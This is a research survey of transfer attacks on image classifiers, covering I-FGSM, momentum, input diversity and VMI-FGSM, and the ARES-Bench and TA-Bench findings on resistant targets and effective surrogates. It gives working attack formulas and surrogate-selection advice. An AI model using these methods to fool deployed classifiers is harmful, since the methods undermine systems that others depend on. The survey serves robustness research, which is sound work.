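# Transfer attacks against foundation-scale pretrained image classifiers

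## How adversarial images are transferred, and what counts as a foundation-scale classifier

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The change can be too faint for a person to notice, so a photograph of a fox still looks like a fox, but the classifier puts it in another class. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and outputs one label from a fixed list. The list usually comes from ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

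An attacker who has the classifier's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can use them to compute an adversarial change to an image. This is called a direct or white-box attack. The weights of many deployed classifiers are hidden, so an attacker may use a transfer attack instead. The attacker crafts the image on a different classifier whose weights are public (the surrogate), then sends it to the hidden classifier (the target). The target often misclassifies the image even when the two networks have different designs and share no weights.

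Most of what researchers know about adversarial transfer comes from surrogate and target models of similar size trained on the same images. Some newer classifiers are built on an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers summarising its content. The encoder is trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images before it is adapted to ImageNet. A foundation-scale classifier is one built on such an encoder, and the strict definition also requires roughly a billion or more parameters (weights). Whether adversarial images made on ordinary ImageNet models fool these classifiers is a separate question from whether images made on one foundation-scale classifier fool another.

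### What the attacker knows and may do

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker by knowledge, goal and capability. In a transfer attack, the attacker knows everything about the surrogate but has no access to the target, so they cannot send it trial images and adjust them based on its outputs. Query attacks do this, but they need a long run of near-identical images, which an operator can spot in the logs.

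The goal in most benchmarks is any wrong label. Forcing one chosen wrong label is strictly harder.

The perturbation budget, ε, determines the attacker's capability. It is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of three colours, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 levels, and 16/255 allows twice that. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image by the full amount at once. Success rates at 8/255 and 16/255 are therefore not comparable, although both budgets are common.

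Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the target's training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built a benchmark called TA-Bench that assumes the attacker knows only the target's training data, and not even how the target resizes and crops incoming images. Keeping this preprocessing, rather than skipping it, raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79% on images made by a basic attack at 8/255 on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The targets were ImageNet classifiers with fewer than about 150 million parameters.

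The assumption that surrogate and target share training data is a poor fit for foundation-scale targets. An attacker can easily find a surrogate trained on ImageNet-1K, but the target may have learned mostly from a web collection the attacker does not have.

### Crafting the image on the surrogate

Write x for the original image, y for its true label and x′ for the changed image. The loss J(x′, y) measures how badly the surrogate does on the true label. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to y: a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The attacker wants the loss as high as the budget permits:

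maximise J(x′, y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The target appears nowhere in this problem. The attacker solves it for the surrogate and hopes.

The standard method is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM. It goes like this:

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up a little.
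3. Throw away the size of the gradient and keep its sign. Move each value one small step α up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Bring back any value that has left the permitted range (the clip).
5. Repeat for T steps.

In symbols, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128 under ε = 8/255. With a step size of 1/255, or one level, a positive gradient of any size raises the value to 121. Eight positive steps in a row bring it to 128. A ninth would give 129, which is clipped back to 128. TA-Bench uses this step size with 100 steps, so clipping happens often. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) instead sets the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so the total change cannot exceed ε.

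Their contribution was a second rule, MI-FGSM, which steps according to a running total of gradients where I-FGSM uses only the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The divisor ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values over the whole image. Dividing by it puts the gradients from all steps on one scale, since their raw sizes vary considerably. The factor μ sets how much of the total from earlier steps is kept, and attackers commonly set it to 1.

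Suppose the scaled gradients at our red value are +5, +3 and −6 (in millionths) over three steps. I-FGSM follows the sign of each gradient, so the value goes to 121, 122 and then 121. With momentum and μ = 1, the running totals are 5, 8 and 2. These are all positive, so the value rises to 121, 122 and then 123, even though the third gradient is negative.

Adding momentum to I-FGSM greatly improves transfer. Dong and colleagues crafted images on Inception-v3, an ImageNet convolutional network, and tested them on the related Inception-v4. Both models have only tens of millions of parameters. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, on every image and the target, Inception-v4, on 22.8%. Momentum kept the surrogate rate at 100% and raised the target rate to 48.8%. FGSM, the one-step method on which both attacks are based, fooled the surrogate on only 72.3% of images but the target on 28.2%,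 so iterating without momentum strengthened the attack on the surrogate but weakened transfer.

### Why an image transfers, and why it often fails to

A little algebra shows what transfer depends on. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · ∇J_target. The algebra is simplest if the budget limits the total length of δ. The best change on the surrogate then points along the surrogate's own gradient, and the rise in the target's loss is roughly

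ε × ‖∇J_target‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. At θ = 0 the transferred image does as well as a direct attack. At 60 degrees it gets half the effect, and at 90 degrees none.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies three factors that affect transfer: the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and how much the surrogate's loss varies. When the surrogate's loss surface is very irregular, the attack climbs a small local peak specific to that trained network, and the image fails even on the same type of network trained on other data. Experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces support this explanation, but the models ranged only from logistic regression to small neural networks, so the results don't show how well the gradients of a billion-parameter encoder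 align with those of a ResNet-50.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why the gradients of separately trained networks line up at all. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that people do not notice. Networks learn to use these patterns because training rewards the use of anything predictive, and a small change to the pixels can flip them. Two networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so a change that flips them for one network tends to flip them for the other.

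Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new set looks entirely mislabelled. Yet networks trained on it reached 43.7% accuracy on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes where guessing gives 10%, so the faint patterns alone had carried real information. The team then built such a set from a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial images made on a ResNet-50.

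The account is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial changes, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that avoid these patterns and do not transfer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a further mechanism. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and pushing on one disturbs others. Models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. In a synthetic task where the team could control the overlaps, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models' overlaps became more alike. Their image models were small transformers trained on small images.

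Both accounts attribute transfer largely to training data. If an encoder trained on billions of web images relies on different faint patterns from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, images transferred from the ResNet should work poorly against it. If it relies on the same patterns, having a billion parameters may not protect it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that shared pretraining is strongly associated with transfer among detectors of faked images, though that task is quite different from ImageNet classification. A shared architecture can also help transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) lists transfer within families, such as from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base, but warns that an attacker cannot count on knowing the target's family.

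Dong and colleagues had already explained the failures more simply: the attack overfits by exploiting quirks of the surrogate. Input augmentation helps an adversarial image generalise by requiring the attack to work on varied versions of that image. Zhao and colleagues compare this to training, where varied versions of the training images help a network generalise.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version of input augmentation that most later attacks build on. At each step, with probability one half, the attack enlarges the current image from 299 pixels a side to a random size below 330, pads it randomly with zeros to 330, and computes the gradient on the result. The perturbation must then raise the loss wherever the object lands, so exploiting quirks of the surrogate that depend on exact pixel positions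 no longer helps. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Inception-v4 as the target and a budget of 15/255, I-FGSM succeeded on 14.8% of images. Adding augmentation raised this to 35.5%, adding momentum raised it to 36.6%, and adding both raised it to 63.9%. Success on the surrogate stayed at 99.9% throughout.

The attacks rank in the same order when the target is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) crafted images on a ResNet-50 at 16/255 and tested them on a standard ImageNet vision transformer with far fewer than a billion parameters. I-FGSM fooled it on 7.5% of images, momentum on 14.5%, and momentum with random resizing on 27.5%. The strongest augmentation attack they compared reached 90.6%. The transformer would have seemed nearly immune if tested only with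 I-FGSM, so a low success rate can reflect a weak attack rather than a resistant target.

More augmentation usually improves transfer. Zhao and colleagues found that averaging over more transformed copies per step helped all five augmentation methods they compared, and TA-Bench combines several kinds of augmentation in one attack. But the effect depends on the surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured average success against four ImageNet targets of under 100 million parameters each, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Random resizing raised success from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was adversarially trained (trained on adversarial images).

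### Two ways to count

Studies report either attack success rate or accuracy under attack. Attack success rate is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the target mislabels afterward. Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images that the target still labels correctly, so a higher value means the target is more resistant.

If the target classified every test image correctly before the attack, its accuracy under attack and the attack's success rate add up to 100%. TA-Bench uses 5,000 images that all its main targets classify correctly, so the 87.79% accuracy quoted above corresponds to a success rate of 12.21%. Li and colleagues prefer to report accuracy because this makes it easier to add targets later. A proper success rate would then require a new set of images that every target classifies correctly.

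If the test set includes images that the target misclassifies before the attack, the success rate and accuracy under attack may not add up to 100%. Suppose a target labels 4,000 of 5,000 clean images correctly, the attack makes it misclassify 1,000 of those, and the 1,000 it already got wrong stay wrong. Accuracy under attack is 3,000 out of 5,000, or 60%. The success rate, measured on the images it first got right, is 1,000 out of 4,000, or 25%, not the 40% obtained by subtracting 60% from 100%. The success rate equals the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy: (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%.

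Even this formula is approximate, because an attack sometimes accidentally corrects a wrong answer. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) checked it on 684 model-attack pairs in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, using visible alterations such as masks and colour shifts. They found that it understated the true rate by an average of 3.09 percentage points.

Some papers call the error rate over all images a success rate, so readers need to check each paper's definition. In Jiang and Chen's experiment with the adversarially trained surrogate, random resizing lowered the attack's success rate against one target, ConvNeXt-B, by 16.2 points when they counted all images and by 19.0 points when they counted only those the target had classified correctly.

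### Sizes and pretraining data

The table sets out the models that matter for the comparison, from the ordinary surrogate to the largest targets. ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Model | Image encoder (million parameters) | With text encoder | Pretraining images (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | – | 1.3 (ImageNet-1K) |
| ViT-Base | 88 | – | 14 (ImageNet-21K) |
| ViT-Large | 307 | – | 14 (ImageNet-21K) |
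| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 400 | 1,136 | 10,000 (WebLI) |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | about 630 | 986 | 5,000 (DFN-5B) |
| EVA-giant | about 1,000 | – | differs between released versions |
| DINOv2-g | 1,100 | – | 142 (LVD-142M) |

ImageNet-21K is the larger labelled collection from which ImageNet-1K is drawn. CLIP and SigLIP 2 train an image encoder and a text encoder together on web images and their captions, so a parameter count may cover one encoder or both. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report 400 million parameters for the SO400M image encoder. Zimmerli and colleagues list 1,136 million for the same model, evidently including the text encoder. For the Base version, the two figures are 86 million and 375 million. The image encoder's count is the better measure here because only that encoder processes the attacked image. By that measure, SO400M and CLIP ViT-H/14 each have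 fewer than a billion parameters.

Reported sizes of pretraining datasets also need checking. WebLI holds 10 billion images and 12 billion captions, but Zimmerli and colleagues report 22 billion images, which appears to be the sum of the two.

DINOv2-g has enough parameters to count as foundation-scale, but Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) trained it on only 142 million images. They picked most of these from 1.2 billion web images for their similarity to curated collections, including ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-22K (the full ImageNet collection). A surrogate trained on ImageNet therefore has more in common with DINOv2-g than it would if the web images had been chosen at random.

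Many benchmarks test no models beyond the third row of the table, ViT-Large, which has 307 million parameters and was trained on 14 million labelled images. Their results don't show how well attacks transfer to the models in the rows below.

### From encoder to ImageNet classifier

An encoder does not give out ImageNet labels by itself, and there are three ways to make it do so.

Fine-tuning adds an output layer that produces 1,000 scores, one per class, and continues training the whole network on ImageNet-1K. Because this can change the encoder's weights, the encoder may learn the faint patterns specific to ImageNet that the surrogate also uses.

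Training a linear layer on frozen features adjusts only the weights that turn the encoder's output into 1,000 class scores. The encoder keeps its pretrained weights. DINOv2-g represents an image patch or a whole image as 1,536 numbers, so a linear layer on one such representation has about 1.5 million weights, or about 0.14% of the classifier's total.

Zero-shot matching requires no training on ImageNet. The text encoder turns 1,000 phrases of the form "a photo of a red fox" into lists of numbers, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the phrase whose list best matches the picture's becomes the label. The largest SigLIP 2 model, with a billion-parameter image encoder, labels 85.0% of ImageNet validation images correctly, and the Base model at ordinary resolution labels 78.2% correctly. The Base model therefore gets more than a fifth of the images wrong before any attack, and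 counting those errors as attack successes would overstate the attack's success rate. ImageNet can still influence a zero-shot classifier indirectly. Tschannen and colleagues point out that the filter used to select the DFN training images was itself fine-tuned on ImageNet.

How a pretrained model is turned into a classifier affects transfer because it determines how much of the final classifier comes from data the surrogate also learned from. Fine-tuned targets plausibly draw the most on this shared data and zero-shot targets the least, though this is a prediction from the feature account, not a measurement.

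### Why size, data and architecture change together

DINOv2-g has about 43 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and was pretrained on about 110 times as many images. It is also a transformer instead of a convolutional network, and it was trained with self-supervision, which uses the images alone, instead of human labels. If DINOv2-g resists transferred adversarial images better, any of these differences could be the reason.

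Developers scale models and datasets together because a billion parameters are largely wasted on a million photographs, and a small network cannot make full use of ten billion. They also tend to put the largest budgets into the newest architecture. This makes it hard to compare the separate effects of model size, dataset size and architecture. Across the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, the correlation between model size and dataset size was 0.59.

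Even within a family, models can differ in training as well as size, so comparing them may not fully isolate the effect of size. The smaller DINOv2 models learned by imitating the largest one (distillation) instead of training from scratch on the same images. All SigLIP 2 sizes train on WebLI, but the Base models at two settings received an extra round of training on examples that a larger model helped select.

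## ARES-Bench: 55 ImageNet models, with and without extra pretraining

ARES-Bench, a robustness benchmark from 2023, tests 55 ImageNet classifiers on unusual photographs, direct attacks and transfer attacks. The classifiers include eight networks in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and the other pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K before training on ImageNet-1K. The two versions have the same architecture and number of parameters, so the extra data is the main difference between them. All 55 models have well under a billion parameters.

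### The 55 models and the eight matched pairs

The 55 models use only 25 networks, because many networks appear several times with different training. Of the eight network families, four are convolutional (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and the newer ConvNeXt) and four are transformers (ViT, XCiT, T2T and Swin). Sizes range from 8 million parameters for DenseNet-121 to 290 million for ViT-L, which the table in the previous section lists as ViT-Large with 307 million. The 290 million figure apparently comes from counting in units of 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million.

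The difference between convolutional networks and transformers matters for transfer. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A ViT cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them, starting at the first layer. Swin restricts self-attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several features borrowed from transformers. It cuts its input into patches, and it has larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers than a ResNet.

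Training varies as follows:

- 24 models had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet-1K.
- 9 had pretraining on ImageNet-21K.
- 3 had self-supervised pretraining.
- 19 had adversarial training, which a later section takes up.

The matched pairs cover the small, base and large versions of ConvNeXt and ViT, and the small and base versions of Swin. Swin-L has no match because it appears only with pretraining. The self-supervised models are a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3, and a ViT-B and a ViT-L trained with MAE. MoCo v3 teaches a network to represent two altered views of one image similarly. MAE hides most of an image's patches and teaches the network to fill them in.

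ARES-Bench took the pretrained models from public releases instead of training both models in each pair with one recipe, so the two may differ in training length or data augmentation as well as in training data. The pairs still come much closer to isolating the effect of pretraining data than a comparison between, say, a ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g.

### VMI-FGSM

The main transfer experiment uses VMI-FGSM, a refinement of the momentum attack MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM computes gradients only at the points it passes through between the original image and the adversarial one. If the surrogate's loss surface is bumpy around those points, the gradients partly reflect bumps that another network does not share. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) proposed correcting each gradient with information from the surrounding area.

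Each step of the attack goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image xₜ.
2. Add a correction vₜ left over from the previous step (zero at the start), scale the result, and add it to the running total gₜ.
3. Make N copies of the current image and shift every pixel value in each copy by a random amount of at most β · ε. Average the gradients at these copies and subtract the gradient at xₜ. The difference is the correction for the next step.
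4. Move every pixel value one step up or down according to the sign of the new running total.

In symbols, with rᵢ for the random shifts:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇J(xₜ, y) + vₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y) + vₜ‖₁

vₜ₊₁ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(xₜ + rᵢ, y) − ∇J(xₜ, y)

Wang and He call v the gradient variance, but it is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. Its effect is easier to see after substituting the second formula into the first. The corrected gradient at step t equals

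(average gradient around xₜ₋₁) + (∇J(xₜ, y) − ∇J(xₜ₋₁, y))

The attack therefore follows the average gradient around its previous point, adjusted for how the gradient has changed since then. A bump at a single point has little effect on the average.

Suppose the gradient at one red value is +4 (in millionths), but the average over the neighbouring copies is −1. The correction is −1 − 4 = −5. If the gradient at the next step is +3, the corrected gradient is −2, so VMI-FGSM adds a negative amount to the running total for that value, where ordinary momentum would add a positive one. If β is 0, the copies are identical to the image, so the correction is zero and the attack is the same as MI-FGSM.

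VMI-FGSM transfers much better than momentum. Wang and He crafted images on Inception-v3 with a budget of 16/255 and counted how often each target mislabelled them. Against Inception-v4, momentum succeeded on 43.6% of images, somewhat fewer than Dong and colleagues had reported, and VMI-FGSM succeeded on 71.7%. Against ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, VMI-FGSM raised the success rate from 35.7% to 60.2%. Both attacks fooled Inception-v3 every time, so the correction improved transfer without weakening the direct attack.

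Wang and He used 20 copies at each of 10 steps, so the attack requires 210 gradients per image, compared with 10 for momentum. The targets in these tests were convolutional networks with at most tens of millions of parameters. ARES-Bench extended the attack to transformers and to models with extra pretraining.

### Settings and how to read the heatmap

ARES-Bench set the budget for every transfer attack at 8/255, half of what Wang and He allowed. VMI-FGSM ran for 20 steps, each using the gradients of the current image and 10 randomly shifted copies, for a total of 220 gradients per image. With β = 1.5, the shifts could reach 12 levels, although the finished image could differ from the original by only 8. Around a red value of 120, for example, the copies range from 108 to 132, while the adversarial image must stay between 112 and 128. Sampling this wider range helps smooth out local bumps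 in the loss.

The team presents the results in two heatmaps, one covering models without adversarial training and the other covering models with it. Each cell pairs one surrogate with one target. Comparing cells with the same surrogate shows which targets best resist the same set of images, while comparing cells with the same target shows which surrogate produces the most effective attacks on it. When the surrogate and target are the same model, the cell records a direct attack rather than a transfer attack.

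Four more attacks, all at 8/255 and 20 steps, serve as a check on whether the results depend on VMI-FGSM:

- MI-FGSM, the plain momentum attack.
- The input-diversity attack of Xie and colleagues, which here resizes and crops the image with probability 0.7.
- A translation-invariant attack, which blurs the gradient to imitate averaging over slightly shifted copies of the image.
- SI-NI-FGSM, which averages gradients over copies of the image at several brightness scales and computes them slightly ahead of the current point, in the direction of the running total.

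These attacks led to the same main findings about architecture as VMI-FGSM. Models without adversarial training were generally less resistant to the input-diversity attack than to the other additions. VMI-FGSM is a strong attack, but another transfer attack could be more effective against a given model at this budget.

### Which architectures resist, and which make good surrogates

Among the models without adversarial training, ViTs were generally the most resistant targets, and transformers resisted much better than convolutional networks. ViTs were also the most resistant to direct attacks with large budgets. The team attributes that result to a smoother loss surface, because a given perturbation does less damage when the loss changes slowly as the pixels change. The approximation in the previous section implies that a small gradient should also help against transferred images.

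The finding about ViTs as transfer targets mixes the effects of architecture and training. Of the eight ViTs without adversarial training, three had ImageNet-21K pretraining and two had MAE pretraining, leaving only three with ordinary ImageNet-1K training. None of the XCiT or T2T models had extra pretraining. If pretraining helps against transferred images, some of the ViT family's apparent advantage comes from its training. The direct-attack comparison avoids this problem because the team also compared the architectures using only models with ordinary training. ViT still came out ahead at large budgets.

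Another possible explanation for the ViTs' resistance is that they rely more on coarse shapes than on fine detail, since adversarial perturbations tend to consist of fine, rapidly varying patterns. The team tested this by blurring each image and finding how much detail a model needed to classify it correctly. A higher score means the model needs finer detail. ResNet-50 scored 32.1 and ViT-B scored 28.5, which fits the explanation, but ResNet-152 scored slightly lower than ViT-B, at 28.3. Needing less fine detail therefore doesn't by itself explain why the ViTs are resistant.

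ConvNeXts were the best surrogates in the benchmark, and images made on them had much higher success rates than images made on other models. The team suggests that ConvNeXt gradients carry information relevant to both convolutional networks and transformers, since a ConvNeXt uses convolutions but follows the layout of a transformer. That is plausible, but the team didn't measure how closely the gradients of different networks align. The result matters for anyone testing a large model, because an attacker limited to ordinary ImageNet models can use a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, which is just as easy to obtain as a ResNet-50. A target that resists images from a ResNet-50 may be considerably weaker against images from a ConvNeXt.

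Adversarial images transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers than between networks of similar design. The team attributes this to differences between the two kinds of network in their gradients, which in the earlier approximation would mean a larger angle θ and a smaller rise in the target's loss. Most foundation-scale classifiers are transformers, so images made on a ResNet-50 would probably be less effective against them even if the pretraining data made no difference.

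Adversarial images may transfer more easily from transformers to other architectures than in the opposite direction. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) also reports that transformers are better at resisting images made on other models, but it found that images made on transformers transfer to other architectures at high rates. Its models had been fine-tuned on a different dataset from the one used in pretraining, which is more realistic than a shared ImageNet training set. The two results are compatible because ARES-Bench compares transfer between architecture families with transfer within one family, and the rate between families can be high but still lower than the rate within one.

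### What pretraining changed in the matched pairs

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved natural robustness in all eight pairs, which is the team's term for average accuracy over ten image sets with no attacker involved. Three of the sets contain ordinary ImageNet-style photographs. Four contain harder images, such as objects in unusual settings or from unusual viewpoints, and three contain synthetic changes such as noise, swapped textures and sketches. In each table cell, the first figure is for the model trained on ImageNet-1K alone and the second is for its pretrained partner. The last column gives the direction of change the team reports for each family under direct attack.

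| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ImageNet validation images (%) | Average over ten image sets (%) | Resistance to direct attack (family) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | 83.2 → 84.6 | 47.7 → 52.2 | higher |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 49.3 → 55.7 | higher |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 84.3 → 86.6 | 51.0 → 57.4 | higher |
| ViT-S | 21 | 74.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 44.6 | higher |
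| ViT-B | 83 | 75.8 → 84.6 | 35.8 → 51.9 | higher |
| ViT-L | 290 | 75.2 → 85.8 | 35.4 → 57.4 | higher |
| Swin-S | 47 | 83.2 → 83.3 | 45.8 → 50.3 | lower |
| Swin-B | 84 | 83.4 → 85.1 | 46.7 → 53.3 | lower |

ViT-L gained the most from extra pretraining, with its average accuracy rising from 35.4% to 57.4%. That average includes ordinary photographs, but on the seven harder sets alone, accuracy rose more, from 19.8% to 46.2%. The improvement is especially clear on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. The benchmark's ordinary ResNet-50 labels 0.1% of them correctly, while ViT-L labels 11.3% correctly without extra pretraining and 56.1% with it. Pretraining therefore enabled ViT-L to classify many photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, but those photographs are naturally hard and contain no perturbation computed to fool the ResNet-50.

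The ViT gains probably don't come only from extra images. MAE pretraining, which used only ImageNet-1K images, raised ViT-L's average by 18.2 points to 53.6%, compared with a gain of 22.0 points from ImageNet-21K pretraining. For ViT-B, the gains were 12.3 and 16.1 points. ViTs have few built-in assumptions about images and learn poorly from ImageNet-1K labels alone. Trained that way, ViT-L has slightly lower validation accuracy than ViT-B, despite having more than three times as many parameters. Much of the ViTs' gain from pretraining came from fixing this weakness. The ConvNeXts and Swins, which train well on ImageNet-1K, gained only 4.5 to 6.6 points.

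The results for direct attacks are less consistent. The team ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong direct attacks, on 1,000 randomly chosen validation images. For each image they searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack succeeded, and they used these budgets to plot accuracy against perturbation size. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised accuracy under attack for ViT and ConvNeXt but lowered it for Swin. The pretrained ViT-L was the most resistant of the models without adversarial training, but these models' curves lie close together, and model size had little to do with their order.

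ARES-Bench suggests that ViTs benefit because they have few built-in assumptions, so more data leads them to learn fewer misleading patterns. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why Swin became easier to attack while its natural robustness improved. The paper's account of self-supervision is less clear, because the main discussion describes MAE as harmful to resistance, especially at large budgets, while the appendix describes it as helpful.

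The ARES-Bench heatmap includes transfer results for eight pairs of models, one in each pair with ImageNet-21K pretraining and one without, tested on images made on the same surrogates, including ResNet-50. The written findings compare only architectures and do not state, for any pair, whether the extra pretraining raised or lowered resistance to images made on ResNet-50.

The other two measurements cannot fill that gap. Natural robustness rose in all eight pairs, including the Swins, whose resistance to direct attack fell, so it is a poor guide to behaviour under attack. Resistance to direct attack is a poor guide to transfer because it depends on the target's own gradient, whereas transfer also depends on how that gradient aligns with the surrogate's. Pretraining could make Swin's gradients larger, which would help a direct attacker, but also less aligned with a ResNet-50's, which would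 hinder a transfer attacker. It could also make them larger without changing their alignment, which would leave Swin weaker against both.

Comparisons within a pair also have to account for the difference in clean accuracy. If a transfer attack fooled both versions of ViT-L on 20% of the images each had classified correctly, accuracy under attack would be 60.2% for the version without pretraining and 68.6% for the pretrained one. The pretrained model would appear 8.4 points more resistant, although the attack was equally successful against both. The Swin-S pair best avoids this problem because pretraining changed its clean accuracy by only 0.1 points.

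### How far the models are from foundation scale

The largest transformer in ARES-Bench, ViT-L, has less than a third as many parameters as DINOv2-g. The gap in training data is far wider, since CLIP ViT-H/14 was trained on about 360 times as many images as ImageNet-21K contains.

The kind of data also differs. A model pretrained on ImageNet-21K learns from more of the same pool of labelled photographs as the surrogate, then trains on ImageNet-1K itself. If networks share vulnerabilities because they learn similar faint patterns from similar images, this is a weak test of how different data affects transfer.

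The team used one web-pretrained encoder, the image half of a ViT-B CLIP model, but only as a starting point for adversarial training. That encoder is not among the 55 models, and the heatmap for models without adversarial training includes no classifier with web-scale pretraining.

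## TA-Bench: stronger attacks tested on EVA, BEiT and other large models

ARES-Bench relied mainly on one transfer attack. TA-Bench, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, covers more than 30 attack methods. Its results show how much a target's apparent resistance depends on the attack used. The targets include versions of EVA and BEiT with about 300 million parameters, but no model with a billion.

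### The ten original models and the fifteen held out

The benchmark starts from ten ImageNet classifiers, each with fewer than about 150 million parameters. Five are convolutional (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B) and four are transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B). The tenth, MLP-Mixer-B, cuts the image into patches like a transformer but combines them with ordinary fully connected layers. Li and colleagues used each model in turn as the surrogate and tested its adversarial images on the other nine, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. All ten models classify the 5,000 unperturbed test images correctly.

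Some attacks have settings that need tuning, and TA-Bench tuned them on 500 other images with the same ten models as targets. A real attacker would not be able to tune against the target models, so TA-Bench added 15 targets that were not used for tuning. Five are conventional convolutional networks: MobileNet V2, DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-101, SENet-154 and RepVGG-B3, which dates from 2021 but follows the old VGG design. The other ten are modern models: ViT-L, DeiT-L, CAFormer-B36, MaxViT-L and the six in this table.

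| Held-out target | Parameters (millions) | Training data beyond ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-L | 304 | ImageNet-22K (about 14 million images) |
| EVA02-L | 305 | ImageNet-22K or Merged-38M (38 million), depending on the version |
| BEiT-L | about 304 | ImageNet-22K |
| Swin V2-L | about 197 | ImageNet-22K |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | about 198 | none or ImageNet-22K, depending on the version |
| EfficientNet-L2 | about 480 | JFT-300M (300 million unlabelled web images) |

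TA-Bench names the architectures but not the exact versions. The figures for the two EVA models come from Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 ImageNet-1k Models*, a listing of models in a public library, and the other rows describe the usual public releases. The same listing gives EVA-giant about 1,013 million parameters, more than three times as many as EVA-L, so a result on EVA-L is weak evidence about EVA-giant.

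EfficientNet-L2 is the only one of the six trained directly on web-scale data. An ImageNet classifier labeled its web images, so EfficientNet-L2 may have picked up some of the faint patterns that ImageNet models share. Web data influenced EVA02-L less directly, through EVA-CLIP, an encoder trained on web images and captions. EVA02-L learned to predict EVA-CLIP's features for hidden patches.

### What resizing and cropping do to an adversarial image

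TA-Bench resizes and crops adversarial images before passing them to the target model, as deployed classifiers usually do. For a ResNet-50 target, it resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and feeds only the central 224 by 224 pixels into the network. Many earlier studies skipped these steps and fed the adversarial image straight into the target.

Both operations weaken the perturbation. Resizing by bilinear interpolation makes each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest old pixels. If the attack raised one pixel by 8 levels and lowered the next by 8, a new pixel halfway between them has no perturbation left. The crop then keeps (224/256)², or about 77%, of the area and discards the perturbation in the outer 23%.

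Preprocessing raised accuracy on I-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50 from 86.16% to 87.79%. The error rate without it was only 13.84%, so preprocessing undid roughly one in eight of the attack's successes. Studies that skip this step make targets look somewhat more vulnerable than they are.

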